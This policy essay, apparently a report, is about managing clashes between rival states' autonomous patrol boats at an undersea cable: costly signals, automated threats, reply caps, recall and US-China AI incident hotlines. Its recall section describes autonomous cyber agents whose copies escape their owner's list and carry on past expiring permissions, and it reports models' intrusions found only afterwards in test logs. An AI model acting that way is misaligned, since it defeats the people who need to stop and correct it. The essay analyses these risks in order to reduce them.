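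By morning, weather data explains the lost link. The fishing boats in the area reported normal positions, so false satellite signals are unlikely. State B's boat kept turning in circles for an hour after the collision and answered no calls. None of its sister boats moved in support. A malfunction is now the best explanation, though State B could have staged the circling.

Over the next two weeks, analysts search the records and find no similar turn in 300 comparable encounters. A recurring software behavior is therefore unlikely, and the main alternative to a fault is a one-off order. If State B then supplies a fault log that matches the radar track second by second, State A can be fairly confident that nobody meant to ram its boat. It could still ask State B to pay for the repairs, but it would have no reason to send a larger patrol.

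## Signalling resolve and restraint when machines meet

State A has concluded that the collision was a fault and has kept its patrol the same size. State B sees only that State A did not respond, and it may take this for patience or for fear. Signalling means using acts or statements to tell a rival what one will or will not do. State A needs to signal if it wants State B to understand why it held back and what it would not tolerate.

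### Why a signal has to cost something

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described tacit bargaining, in which rivals who can't or won't talk settle on limits by watching each other's moves. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Limits in war work similarly, so a rule against all poison gas is easier to settle on than a rule that allows a little. Agreed competition applies much the same idea to cyberspace.

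Tacit bargaining can settle where a limit lies, but it doesn't show whether a state will defend that limit. State A can say it will defend the cable even if it won't. Suppose State B thinks there is a 30% chance that State A means it. If a bluffing state would be just as likely to make the same statement, State B has no reason to change its estimate. But if 90% of determined states would send a certain signal and only 10% of bluffers would, State B should raise its estimate to 79% when it sees that signal.

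To deter bluffing, the signal must require a sacrifice greater than the value of the waters to a state that hardly cares about them, but smaller than their value to a state that does.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a government can make its signals credible. It sinks costs when it spends money at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it ensures that it will suffer later if it backs down, usually by making a public threat that voters will remember. In his model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying their hands also creates a greater risk of war.

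Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more mechanisms by considering when the sender bears the cost of a signal and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example at the cable |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens | State A buys four more boats |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | State A's defence minister promises on television to block any boat that touches the cable |
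| Instalment cost | Later, whatever happens | State A commits itself to keeping a crewed ship nearby for three years |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | State A leaves a deposit with a neutral insurer, which returns part of it for each year in which State A's boats hit nobody |

Quek also tested all four kinds of cost in experiments. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. If this holds for governments, a state that spends a little on showing resolve may gain no credibility unless the cost is reducible.

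*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same four mechanisms to AI. Its examples include public promises to test models (tied hands), expensive test facilities (sunk costs), continuing verification of AI systems (instalment costs) and investment in models that people can interpret (reducible costs). Most of these signal care more than resolve. If a navy pays for a large test range, it shows that it takes accidents seriously, but a rival still doesn't know what its boats will do at the cable.

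### What machines take away from a signal

A captain who puts a crewed ship in a rival's path risks the crew's lives, while a state that sends an uncrewed boat risks only the price of the boat. Even a state that hardly cared about the waters, valuing them at $5 million, could lose twenty $200,000 boats in a successful bluff and still gain $1 million.

*Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* draws a similar conclusion from theory. It predicts that autonomous weapons will make little difference to crises between roughly equal rivals, because signalling credibly will still mean giving up or risking a lot, including people's safety. In an unequal contest, the stronger side can use autonomous weapons to signal credibly without the more expensive methods.

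The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that a cheap weapon can be a strong signal. *Cheap fights, credible threats* reports her survey of 259 foreign military officers, which found costly signals less credible than theorists had assumed. She argues in Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* that resolve is now "more about sustaining than initiating action". On that view, a cheap drone shows that its owner can keep fighting.

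Her clearest case is a state with armed drones facing one without them, but at the cable both sides have boats, so both can keep going. Still, the two positions are compatible if the patrol is considered as a whole. Sending one boat is little evidence of resolve, but sending boats every night for a year is an instalment cost, which a state that hardly cared would probably stop paying.

Software causes a different problem, because nobody can see a response rule from outside the boat. State A could show State B the code, but it would struggle to prove that its boats were running that code, or would still be running it next week. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses whether the United States could assure rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and describes a related difficulty called the type shift problem. Signalling theory usually assumes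 that a state's aims stay fixed, but leaders are replaced and people change their minds. A patrol boat's behaviour can change even faster, because a software update can alter it overnight.

Cyber threats have the opposite weakness, since proving a threat can destroy it. To convince State B that it can disable State B's fleet computers, State A would have to show that it already has access to them, and State B would then lock it out. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) offers a partial answer, which is that a rival that sees one new capability is likely to infer that its owner is hiding better ones. State A could therefore reveal a way in that it expects to lose anyway, such as a flaw that the software's maker is about to fix. But a state with no other way in could do the same, so State B can't tell whether State A has one.

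The first recipient of a signal may also be a machine. It is reasonable to worry that autonomous systems understand signals less well than people do, though Sacks, a captain in the US Marine Corps Reserve, overstates what RAND's game showed by writing that war games "have demonstrated" this. If one of State A's boats slows down, switches on its lights and moves away, State B's software may record only that a target lost speed. If State B's officer looks at the screen only when an alarm sounds, no one in State B will learn that State A held back.

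State A should therefore choose signals that the other side's software already measures, such as distance, speed and heading. A response rule also needs to register signs of restraint, such as withdrawals. A program that counts only hostile acts will treat a rival that backs away every night much like one that hasn't attacked yet.

### Letting a machine make the threat

The usual illustration of commitment is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it in time to swerve. A state could make a similar commitment by handing the decision to a machine, since fear would not change what the program does.

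Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea with nuclear threats. People in Britain read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically.

Among 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of a nuclear launch by about 12 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat rose from 10.9% to 20%. In a second survey of about 1,060 people, which used milder wording, automation again made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

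The 117 members of Parliament in the third experiment reacted differently. They put the chance of a launch at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, yet their support for defying the threat was about nine points lower when it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimate, or thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. Automation also raised the public's estimate of the likelihood of an accidental launch by over 13 points, but it did not raise the politicians' estimate.

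These results give some support to the idea that automation makes threats more effective, at least in theory. But the scenario stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, which removed the main practical difficulty. At the cable, State B would have no such confirmation. Schwartz and Horowitz also note that a government's claim to have turned on such a system is less believable when the stakes are low, because the government has less reason to run the risk.

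History offers little support for the tactic. In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that states avoid tying their hands so that they can back out of unwanted wars. According to a summary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), he finds essentially no cases in which brinkmanship won concessions, and that states rarely let computers start wars. Even Dead Hand, the Soviet system for retaliating after a nuclear strike on the leadership, passed the final decision to an officer in a bunker. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret during the Cold War, so it could hardly have worked as a signal.

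Reiter's evidence is about war. Governments may be more willing to automate a reply that only blocks or jams, which would make such commitments more common at the cable than in a nuclear crisis, but no easier to see.

### When the rival knows where the line is

Sacks examines a case similar to the cable case. A state enforces a naval blockade with autonomous weapons that attack any foreign craft within a set distance, and an aggressor approaches with crewed ships. The result depends on whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the aggressor understands what they will do.

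| | The aggressor believes the warning | The aggressor is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapons behave predictably** | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| **The weapons behave unpredictably** | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable, because both sides know what will happen if the line is crossed. A bluffed tripwire deters only until the aggressor begins to doubt it. Even if the weapons are reliable, their reliability doesn't deter a rival who is unaware of it because they were tested in secret. Sacks therefore recommends testing in the open, even though a rival can study the tests and look for weaknesses.

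The framework is theoretical, and it leaves out two problems. First, a weapon that predictably attacks anything crossing a line will also attack a fishing boat that loses its steering and drifts across. Second, a rival that knows exactly where the line is can stay just outside it indefinitely. State B's boats could stay 201 metres from the cable, film everything and claim, with some justification, that they have respected the limit.

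In Sacks's scenario, the approaching ships have people aboard who can read the warning and turn round. If the aggressor's craft are autonomous too, they will turn round only if someone has programmed them to.

### When both sides commit

Two drivers heading straight at each other will crash if both throw away their steering wheels to show they won't swerve. Similarly, suppose two boats meet, and each can hold its course or give way. If one holds and the other gives way, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both give way, neither gains or loses. If both hold, they collide and each loses C, which is more than 1.

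When neither side knows the other's choice, game theory predicts that each will hold with a probability q at which holding and giving way are equally good on average:

(1 − q) − Cq = −q, so q = 1/C

Suppose each side's loss from a collision is 10 with crews aboard and 3 without. With crews, each side holds one time in ten, so they collide in one encounter in a hundred. Without crews, each side holds one time in three, so they collide in one encounter in nine. If C is the loss from one collision, each side's average loss from collisions per encounter is 1/C. Removing the crews therefore raises that average from 0.1 to 0.33, even though each collision is less than a third as bad.

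The model shows how cheap machines could make commitment more tempting and leave both sides worse off, though its figures are invented and navies don't choose their rules at random.

The result depends on neither side seeing the other's commitment first. If State B learns and believes that State A's boats will hold their course, it does better to give way. If both navies secretly install such a rule in the same month, neither deters the other, and their boats collide the first time they meet head-on.

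Two public rules can also conflict. Suppose State A announces a keep-out distance of 200 metres around each of its boats, and State B announces 300 metres around each of its own. If a State A boat is 250 metres from a State B boat, it is following State A's rule but breaking State B's. If State B's boat responds automatically, State A sees an unprovoked attack.

A commitment is safer if it needs no further action. If a boat stops above the cable and stays there, the other side must decide whether there is a collision. If both sides do this, both boats end up stationary. The tactic relies on the approaching boat's collision avoidance, so State A should first watch how State B's boats behave around buoys and anchored trawlers.

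### Restraint that a rival can check

A promise of restraint is harder to make credible than a threat, because a state planning an attack also has a strong incentive to promise restraint. Patell and Guest doubt that public promises are enough, because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if their own country gains by it. They also describe a power shift problem, where a state's conduct today may reveal little about how it would behave with much more power.

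Drones may make reassurance harder still. In an article quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto argue that constant surveillance and low-risk strikes complicate clear threats and assurances of restraint. Their cases come from counterterrorism, where remotely controlled drones targeted people who could not respond in kind, so the findings apply only loosely to two equal fleets.

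Patell and Guest's alternative is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes the feared act very difficult or impossible. Most such guarantees against the threats they discuss depend on technology that doesn't exist yet, but at the cable they are simple. State A could remove the grapples from two of its four boats, and State B could confirm this with a camera. A software lock on the grapple would prevent the same accidents but reassure State B much less, because State B can't see it. A dockyard could refit the grapples in a day, so the reassurance lasts only until the boats next go home, though that may be long enough for a low-level dispute.

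A record of good behaviour also helps. If State A's boats have met State B's 300 times and never come closer than 200 metres, State B can be 95% confident that the chance of a closer approach is below about 1% per encounter. That calculation assumes that the software hasn't changed and that the next encounter resembles the earlier ones. A software update therefore resets the count, and a crisis may do so too, because 300 uneventful encounters show little about how the boats will respond when someone grapples one of them.

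### The signals available at the cable

The table compares six signals that State A could send without State B's agreement.

| Signal | What it conveys | How State B may misread it | How State A would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Where the limit lies, and that the government has staked its reputation on it | As talk for voters at home, or as a wider threat than State A meant | State B's officials misquote it, or its boats carry on as before |
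| Fixed keep-out distance | A limit that both sides' sensors can measure | As a claim to own the water inside it | State B protests about sovereignty or crosses the line on purpose |
| Transponders and lights | Whose boat it is, and that it isn't hiding | As a decoy, or as preparation for an attack if a fault switches them off | State B's boats treat lit and unlit boats alike |
| Reversible damage, such as ten seconds of jamming | That State A can do harm and has chosen to stop | As the first stage of an attack | State B's reply is harsher than the act, or it reports lasting damage |
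| Visible change of autonomy level | That State A's replies no longer wait for a person | As preparation for an attack, or as recklessness | State B automates more of its own fleet or brings up crewed ships |
| People aboard | That State A accepts a risk to lives | As a boarding party | State B's boats come closer, or State B puts its own people aboard |

The keep-out distance is the best signal to start with. It is simple enough for tacit bargaining, and State B's software probably measures distance already. The signal works better if State A explains it publicly, because State B would otherwise have to infer the distance from how State A's boats move. State A should say that the line protects the boats and the cable and is not a claim to the water.

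Transponders, which broadcast a vessel's identity and position, are cheap and slightly useful. They do more to prevent honest mistakes than to convince a suspicious rival, because a boat can broadcast a false identity.

Reversible damage is riskier than the term suggests. Ten seconds of jamming may have no effect on a boat in open water but cause one near the shore to hit rocks. State B also can't tell that the jamming is limited until it stops, and by then its boats may have responded. To prevent this, State A would have to announce the duration beforehand, which would warn State B to change frequency.

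A change in autonomy level is harder to judge. Sacks notes that openly switching a weapon to autonomous mode can show determination. State B can't see the switch, but it can time how quickly State A's boats respond. If they respond within half a second, no person is approving each response. A slow response doesn't show that a person is involved, because software can wait. State A can therefore show convincingly that it has taken people out of the decision, but it can't show as convincingly that it has put them back.

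That signal may also anger State B. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* mentions research suggesting that national security experts forgive an error, such as an accidental shootdown, more readily when a human makes it than when an AI-directed system does. Some would retaliate mainly to punish the rival for delegating a lethal decision to a machine. The article gives few details of the research, so this is weak evidence, but a state that advertises that its systems are autonomous should expect little sympathy after an accident.

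Putting people aboard puts the most at risk of any signal and is probably the most convincing. Sacks cites the political scientist Glenn Snyder's image of deployed troops as a plate-glass window that an attacker has to break. The American brigade sent to West Berlin in 1961 served this purpose. But Lin-Greenberg's war game suggested that losing a crew makes a military response much more likely. A crewed ship a few kilometres away would convey some of the same resolve and put fewer people within reach of a faulty boat.

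CSET points out that sending several signals can strengthen the message or confuse it. State B won't know what to believe if State A's foreign ministry promises restraint in the same week that its navy demonstrates a new grapple. CSET recommends including costly signals in tabletop exercises, and State A can also test less costly ones at sea. It could toss a coin each evening to decide whether its boats show their lights, then compare how close State B's boats come with and without them. If the lights make no difference after sixty nights, State B's machines probably aren't responding to them.

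### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

The most ambitious plan for this kind of signalling concerns AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to fear any rival that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. States would therefore threaten to sabotage such a project before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

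Their example of an escalation ladder runs from spying to open conflict:

1. Espionage against AI developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, or the deletion of code.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
5. Broader hostilities, including large attacks on many data centres and threats to assets unrelated to AI.

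Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to spell out this ladder and make it common knowledge that they are ready to use it, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

The second rung, covert sabotage, conflicts with that aim. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which gives an attacker cover, and that some cyberattacks leave few overt signs. Covert sabotage is therefore less likely to cause a diplomatic crisis, but it is also useless as a warning, because a laboratory that blames its failed training run on bad luck will start again. The reverse mistake is also possible. Hugging Face took an intrusion that nobody had ordered for a deliberate attack. If two governments were expecting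 sabotage, either could mistake an accident like that for escalation.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence and finds most of them in doubt. MIRI is a research institute that wants to halt frontier AI development, so it has reason to prefer an earlier limit, but its objections don't depend on that preference.

First, it is hard to see when a state has crossed the line. Hendrycks's example of such a line is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. But AI speeds up research gradually, so a state could approach that point in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Once a rival detected the last step, it might have very little time to respond. Inspections would help, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to admit inspectors because of the threat of sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because a state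 needs to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish it.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage can stop a project. Developers track their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, a very sophisticated attack, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both carried on, but more slowly. If delay is all that sabotage achieves, a state that believes its survival is at stake won't stop. Its rival would then have to go beyond a limited threat, for example by threatening to attack assets unrelated to AI.

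AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name implies. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, which is hard to overlook, while MAIM relies on striking first, based on intelligence about what a rival is building. A mistake in that intelligence could cause the attack that the threat was meant to prevent.

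*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. The first claim is plausible, since states already spy on and sabotage projects they fear. The second requires clear signals, which covert sabotage does not provide. A government that wanted its attack to count as a warning would have to admit to it, say what would make it stop attacking, and accept that the rival would then block the access the attack had used.

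## Stopping an exchange that is under way

When two boats start jamming each other, the ways to stop them depend on how quickly they respond to each other. If they respond within seconds, only limits built in beforehand can work, because a commander needs minutes to recall a boat and governments usually need hours to talk. The case for built-in limits is theoretical, while the evidence on hotlines between governments comes from real crises that people managed.

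### Limits that act within seconds

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of replies. Suppose State A's boats may make three hostile replies in an hour, after which they may only protect themselves until the duty officer resets the count. State B jams first, and each side then replies 1.2 times as hard as the act it answers. State B answers State A's third reply, but State A does not reply again. State B's boat then has nothing to answer, so the exchange ends after six replies at about 3 times the starting severity. Without the cap, it would pass 100 times that level in 26 seconds.

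The cap shortens the exchange no matter which rule State B uses, although State B's last reply could still be harsh. The cap does not help against a boat that jams because its owner wants the cable.

The cap should cover the whole fleet. If each of the four boats were allowed three replies and they took turns, State A would reply twelve times and severity would reach about 80 times the starting level. But a boat that loses contact with the others can't see a shared count, so State A should divide the allowance in advance, for instance by giving each boat one reply to use when it is cut off.

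A boat that reaches the cap stops fighting back, even though it may still be under attack. State B could use three short bursts of jamming to make State A's boat reach the cap, then send in a boat with a grapple. State A can limit the damage by counting only hostile replies toward the cap, so that a boat can always change frequency or pull free. It can also set the cap at random between two and four, so that State B doesn't know when the boat has reached it.

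A cap on severity limits how severe a machine's reply can be, whatever it is replying to. On its own, the cap doesn't end the exchange. Two boats capped at five times the starting level would reach that level after nine replies and then repeat it indefinitely. Combined with a cap on the number of replies, it limits the total harm State A's machines can do. For example, three replies with a severity of at most 2 add up to no more than 6.

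The drawback is that State B can work out the harshest automatic reply it will face. If that is ten seconds of jamming, State B may decide that seizing a $200,000 boat is worth it. Deterring the seizure then depends on people ordering heavier replies, and on State B expecting them to. Under the cautious ladder of permissions, State A's boats can't jam without approval, so both caps matter mainly once the officer has approved jamming or the government has loosened the rules.

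A time-out makes a machine wait before it replies, and cancel the reply if the signal has stopped by then. The trading pause of 2010 lasted five seconds, but a boat needs a longer one to give a person time to look at the screen. If State A's boats wait 30 seconds and State B's still answer within one, 26 replies take nearly seven minutes. Many brief false alarms would also pass without a reply. However, State A's boats would be jammed for 30 seconds each time before they replied. A rival that knows the interval can act just after State A's reply and be sure of 30 seconds without another. Varying the wait at random makes this harder to plan but doesn't remove the delay.

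Geographic limits stop a boat from jamming or grappling outside a set area, which keeps a clash at the cable from spreading to a harbour. They also end any pursuit at the edge of the area, so State B could seize a boat and tow it across the line. State B could also send false satellite signals, which could make a boat inside the area switch off its jammer or, worse, make a boat that has strayed outside leave it on. State A can have each boat compare its satellite position with something harder to fake, such as radar bearings to the coast, and stop all hostile acts if the two disagree. This check keeps a misled boat from acting outside the area, but State B can still use false signals to stop a boat inside it from jamming or grappling.

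A limit on distance is of little use on a network, because an attacker may work through a server in any country. A list of the computers on which a program may act serves the same purpose.

A machine's main program shouldn't be the only thing enforcing these limits, because the fault that started the exchange may also have broken the program's counter. A separate timer that cuts the jammer's power after a set number of bursts would still work.

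### When the link fails

Each boat also needs a safe default for when it hears nothing from shore. Its permission for hostile acts should lapse, for instance when it misses a signal that the shore sends every minute. A 26-second exchange can start and finish between two signals, so the default can't replace the caps. If the interval were much shorter, the fleet would lose its permission every time a storm briefly weakened the link.

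Choosing where the boat should go is harder. If it stops, it may drift into a rival or become easy to seize. If it goes home, State B can clear the cable of patrols by jamming four links, and can lie in wait along its route home. If it continues the patrol, it can keep watch, but nobody can call it off.

A mixed default is harder to exploit. Two boats could withdraw half a kilometre and keep filming while the other two went home by randomly chosen routes. State B would then have weakened the patrol without removing it.

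When a network defence loses contact with its operators, it should keep isolating infected computers, because an intruder may have cut the connection on purpose. But it should stop any action outside its owner's network.

### Recalling machines within minutes

A commander who can still reach a machine may order it to stop hostile acts, return home or shut down. Shutting down is often the worst choice, because a boat that is shut down drifts and a network without its defence program is open to the next intruder. It is usually better to first order the machine to stop hostile acts but keep steering or defending itself.

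The duty officer should be able to order a halt alone and need a superior's approval only to resume. Waiting for approval to stop would lose minutes in which the fighting could escalate, and the officer may already hesitate to stop while the other side is still attacking.

American officials caught the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship in time because a boarding party takes a while to arrive. When two jammers are side by side, there is no such delay in which people could catch an error.

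Jamming is the most obvious obstacle to a recall. State A can send the order by several routes, such as satellite, direct radio and sound through the water, because a rival is less likely to block them all.

The boat also has to check that the order is genuine, and a long check may fail over a poor link. But a forged order to stop does less harm than a forged order to attack, so State A could accept weaker proof for stopping. A short code might suspend hostile acts for ten minutes, while an order to return home would still require a full check. If State B stole the short code, it could then suspend the boat's hostile acts for ten minutes but could not send the boat home.

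Recall is harder for autonomous cyber agents, because many copies of an agent may be running on different machines. Some of those machines may belong to other people, and the agent's owner may not have a complete list of them. Even a reliable recall order will probably miss some copies. If it has a 99% chance of reaching each of 200 copies, independently of the others, it has only a 13% chance of reaching them all. Stopping a copy also doesn't undo the changes it has already made to a system.

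Permission that expires works better here than an order to stop, because a copy that receives no message stops when its permission runs out. The owner should also record where every copy runs and limit their number. These measures depend on the agent respecting them, so an agent that someone has tampered with, or that is pursuing its goal in an unintended way, may carry on. If it does, the owner has to disconnect the machines under the owner's control and warn the owners of the other machines where copies are running.

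People can recall an agent only if they know it has got out. Anthropic discovered its models' intrusions by searching the records of old test runs, after the intrusions had ended.

### The channels between China and the United States

Governments are slower still, and the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, are only starting to build a channel for such incidents. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the two countries also set up an AI dialogue, with another session due in November, and their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". *Trump, Xi agree to establish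 AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House announced the same channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks. Its leaders are Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent describes an "incident line" and says he wants the two sides to agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and hackers who don't work for a state. The line would suit a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would be less suited to a collision between naval boats because neither official commands a fleet.

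As of 17 November, neither government had explained publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would be reportable or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, argued that the two sides must still settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what follows if one side fails to report. Consequences for failing to report will be hard to enforce, because often only the side that stays silent knows an incident occurred.

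The US and Chinese militaries' crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon said they discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information quickly, but gave no details. It was the group's first meeting since the September summit. China's defence ministry counts it as the fourth overall, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), although UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* and Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* both call it the first.

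The group had already met in October 2020, when the Pentagon said both sides agreed on the importance of mechanisms for timely communication in a crisis, according to the South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention*. The Pentagon's statement six years later was much the same, which suggests that progress has been slow.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, and Xi called for closer communication on AI to prevent safety risks, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military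 SI*. Reports of the meeting give no staffing, threshold or opening date for the incident channel. There also appears to be no public report that the November session of the AI dialogue took place. The meeting therefore renewed political support for the channel but apparently didn't make it usable.

### The call that China refused

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The United States called it a spy balloon, while China said it was a civilian research craft that had blown off course. The American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart straight after the shootdown. China refused, even though the balloon had no crew, nobody was hurt and China itself called the flight an accident. A call about the cable could fail too.

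According to AsiaOne, Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A rigid hierarchy also discourages junior officers from acting on their own initiative.

China may also refuse contact as a form of protest. According to UA.News, China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The hotline was still suspended when the balloon crossed the United States. The two governments agreed to restore it only in November 2023 and have used it little since.

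If Freeman is right, leaders could approve a few standard messages in advance, so that an officer could send one without waiting for a political decision, but prepared messages won't help much if the silence is meant as punishment. Both explanations fit the balloon case, so State A should plan for its call to go unanswered. It could send a written notice at the same time as the call, since State B can read a notice without agreeing to talk.

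### What to say, and who should say it

In September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. According to AsiaOne, Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity and that the other country might retaliate before understanding what had happened. A government could use the hotline to explain that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Neither government has publicly endorsed the idea.

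"Under investigation" will usually be the only honest description in the first hour. A jammed rudder makes an act accidental. Overreach by the software, or a hijacking, makes it unauthorised. But State B may need days to tell these apart, and if it reports an accident that turns out to be something else, State A will trust its next message less. The description is also of little use by itself. A message from State B after a collision should cover:

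- which boat was involved, where and when
- whether the act was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation
- what State B has already done to stop it
- what its other boats will do next, and by what time
- when State B will call again.

At the cable, the two duty officers should speak first, because they can see the boats and order them to stop. They need an interpreter or a shared set of coded messages, and someone has to cover the line at night. A second line should connect officials who can speak for their governments, since a duty officer can't promise that a minister won't retaliate. If the first call about a naval boat goes to a finance ministry, the staff there will have to contact the navy before they can answer.

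State A shouldn't give much weight to State B's claim alone that the collision was an accident, but it can more easily check a statement about the next few minutes. If State B announces that its boats will be two kilometres away by 02:30, State A can track them on radar. State A still won't know why the collision happened, but seeing the boats leave may be enough for it to delay a response. State A should also watch for stalling, since State B could say it is investigating while its boats keep towing away one of State A's.

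To convince State A about the cause, State B still has to share its logs. State A will also find State B's account easier to believe if State B has already reported, say, twenty small faults that State A would never have noticed. But states may be unwilling to share this kind of information. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump says of American AI that he is "not looking to open it up" to China.

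### A time budget for the cable

The table compares three ways to stop an exchange in which each reply is 1.2 times as severe as the last. It assumes that a recall reaches the boats after 3 minutes, that the duty officers speak after 15 minutes and that ministers speak after two hours. The figures show how severe the exchange has become by each of these times, as a multiple of the first act. The times are guesses, and the balloon case suggests that two hours is optimistic.

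| Means of stopping | Jamming, one reply a second | Jamming, if State A waits 30 seconds before each reply | Blocking, one move every 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, after 3 minutes | Over 100 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Call between duty officers, after 15 minutes | Over 100 | Over 100 | 5 |
| Call between ministers, after 2 hours | Over 100 | Over 100 | Over 100 |

A cap of three replies by State A would hold all three exchanges to about 3 times the starting level without human intervention. In the fast exchange, no other measure in the table takes effect in time. The 26 seconds pass before the officer has read the alarm, and by then the boats have probably escalated as far as they can. With a 30-second wait, the recall might work in time. When the boats must move to reply, even the call between duty officers can interrupt them.

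In fast exchanges, a hotline is useful for preventing a second round. After the jamming, State B's navy may want to send more boats, and State A's government may consider attacking the depot that launched the first ones. People make those decisions over hours, so a call within two hours can still change them.

The officers should also agree on when to switch automatic replies back on. If a faulty sensor caused the first exchange and nobody has repaired it, resetting the counters will let the same fault start another. Until both sides have checked their logs, the boats can stay limited to steering, filming and backing away.

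## Agreeing on rules between rivals

A call between two duty officers is more likely to succeed if both states have already agreed on what their boats may do. No rivals appear to have agreed on rules written for autonomous patrols, so the evidence comes from crewed navies and from cyber operations run by people.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped each other, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. Summaries by the Federation of American Scientists and by Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area*, give its main rules:

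- Ships keep well clear of each other, and a ship that is watching another stays far enough away not to endanger or embarrass it.
- Neither side hinders the other's formations or manoeuvres in heavy traffic.
- Neither side simulates an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, launches objects towards the other's ships or shines lights on their bridges.
- Ships that manoeuvre close together use international signals, and warn others when submarines are exercising nearby.
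- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.

A protocol added in 1973 banned simulated attacks on non-military ships too.

The agreement sets no minimum distance. The Soviet side wanted one, but the US Navy insisted on general rules of conduct. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the agreement was possible only because the Soviet side gave way, on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question. The question was still unsettled 45 years later.

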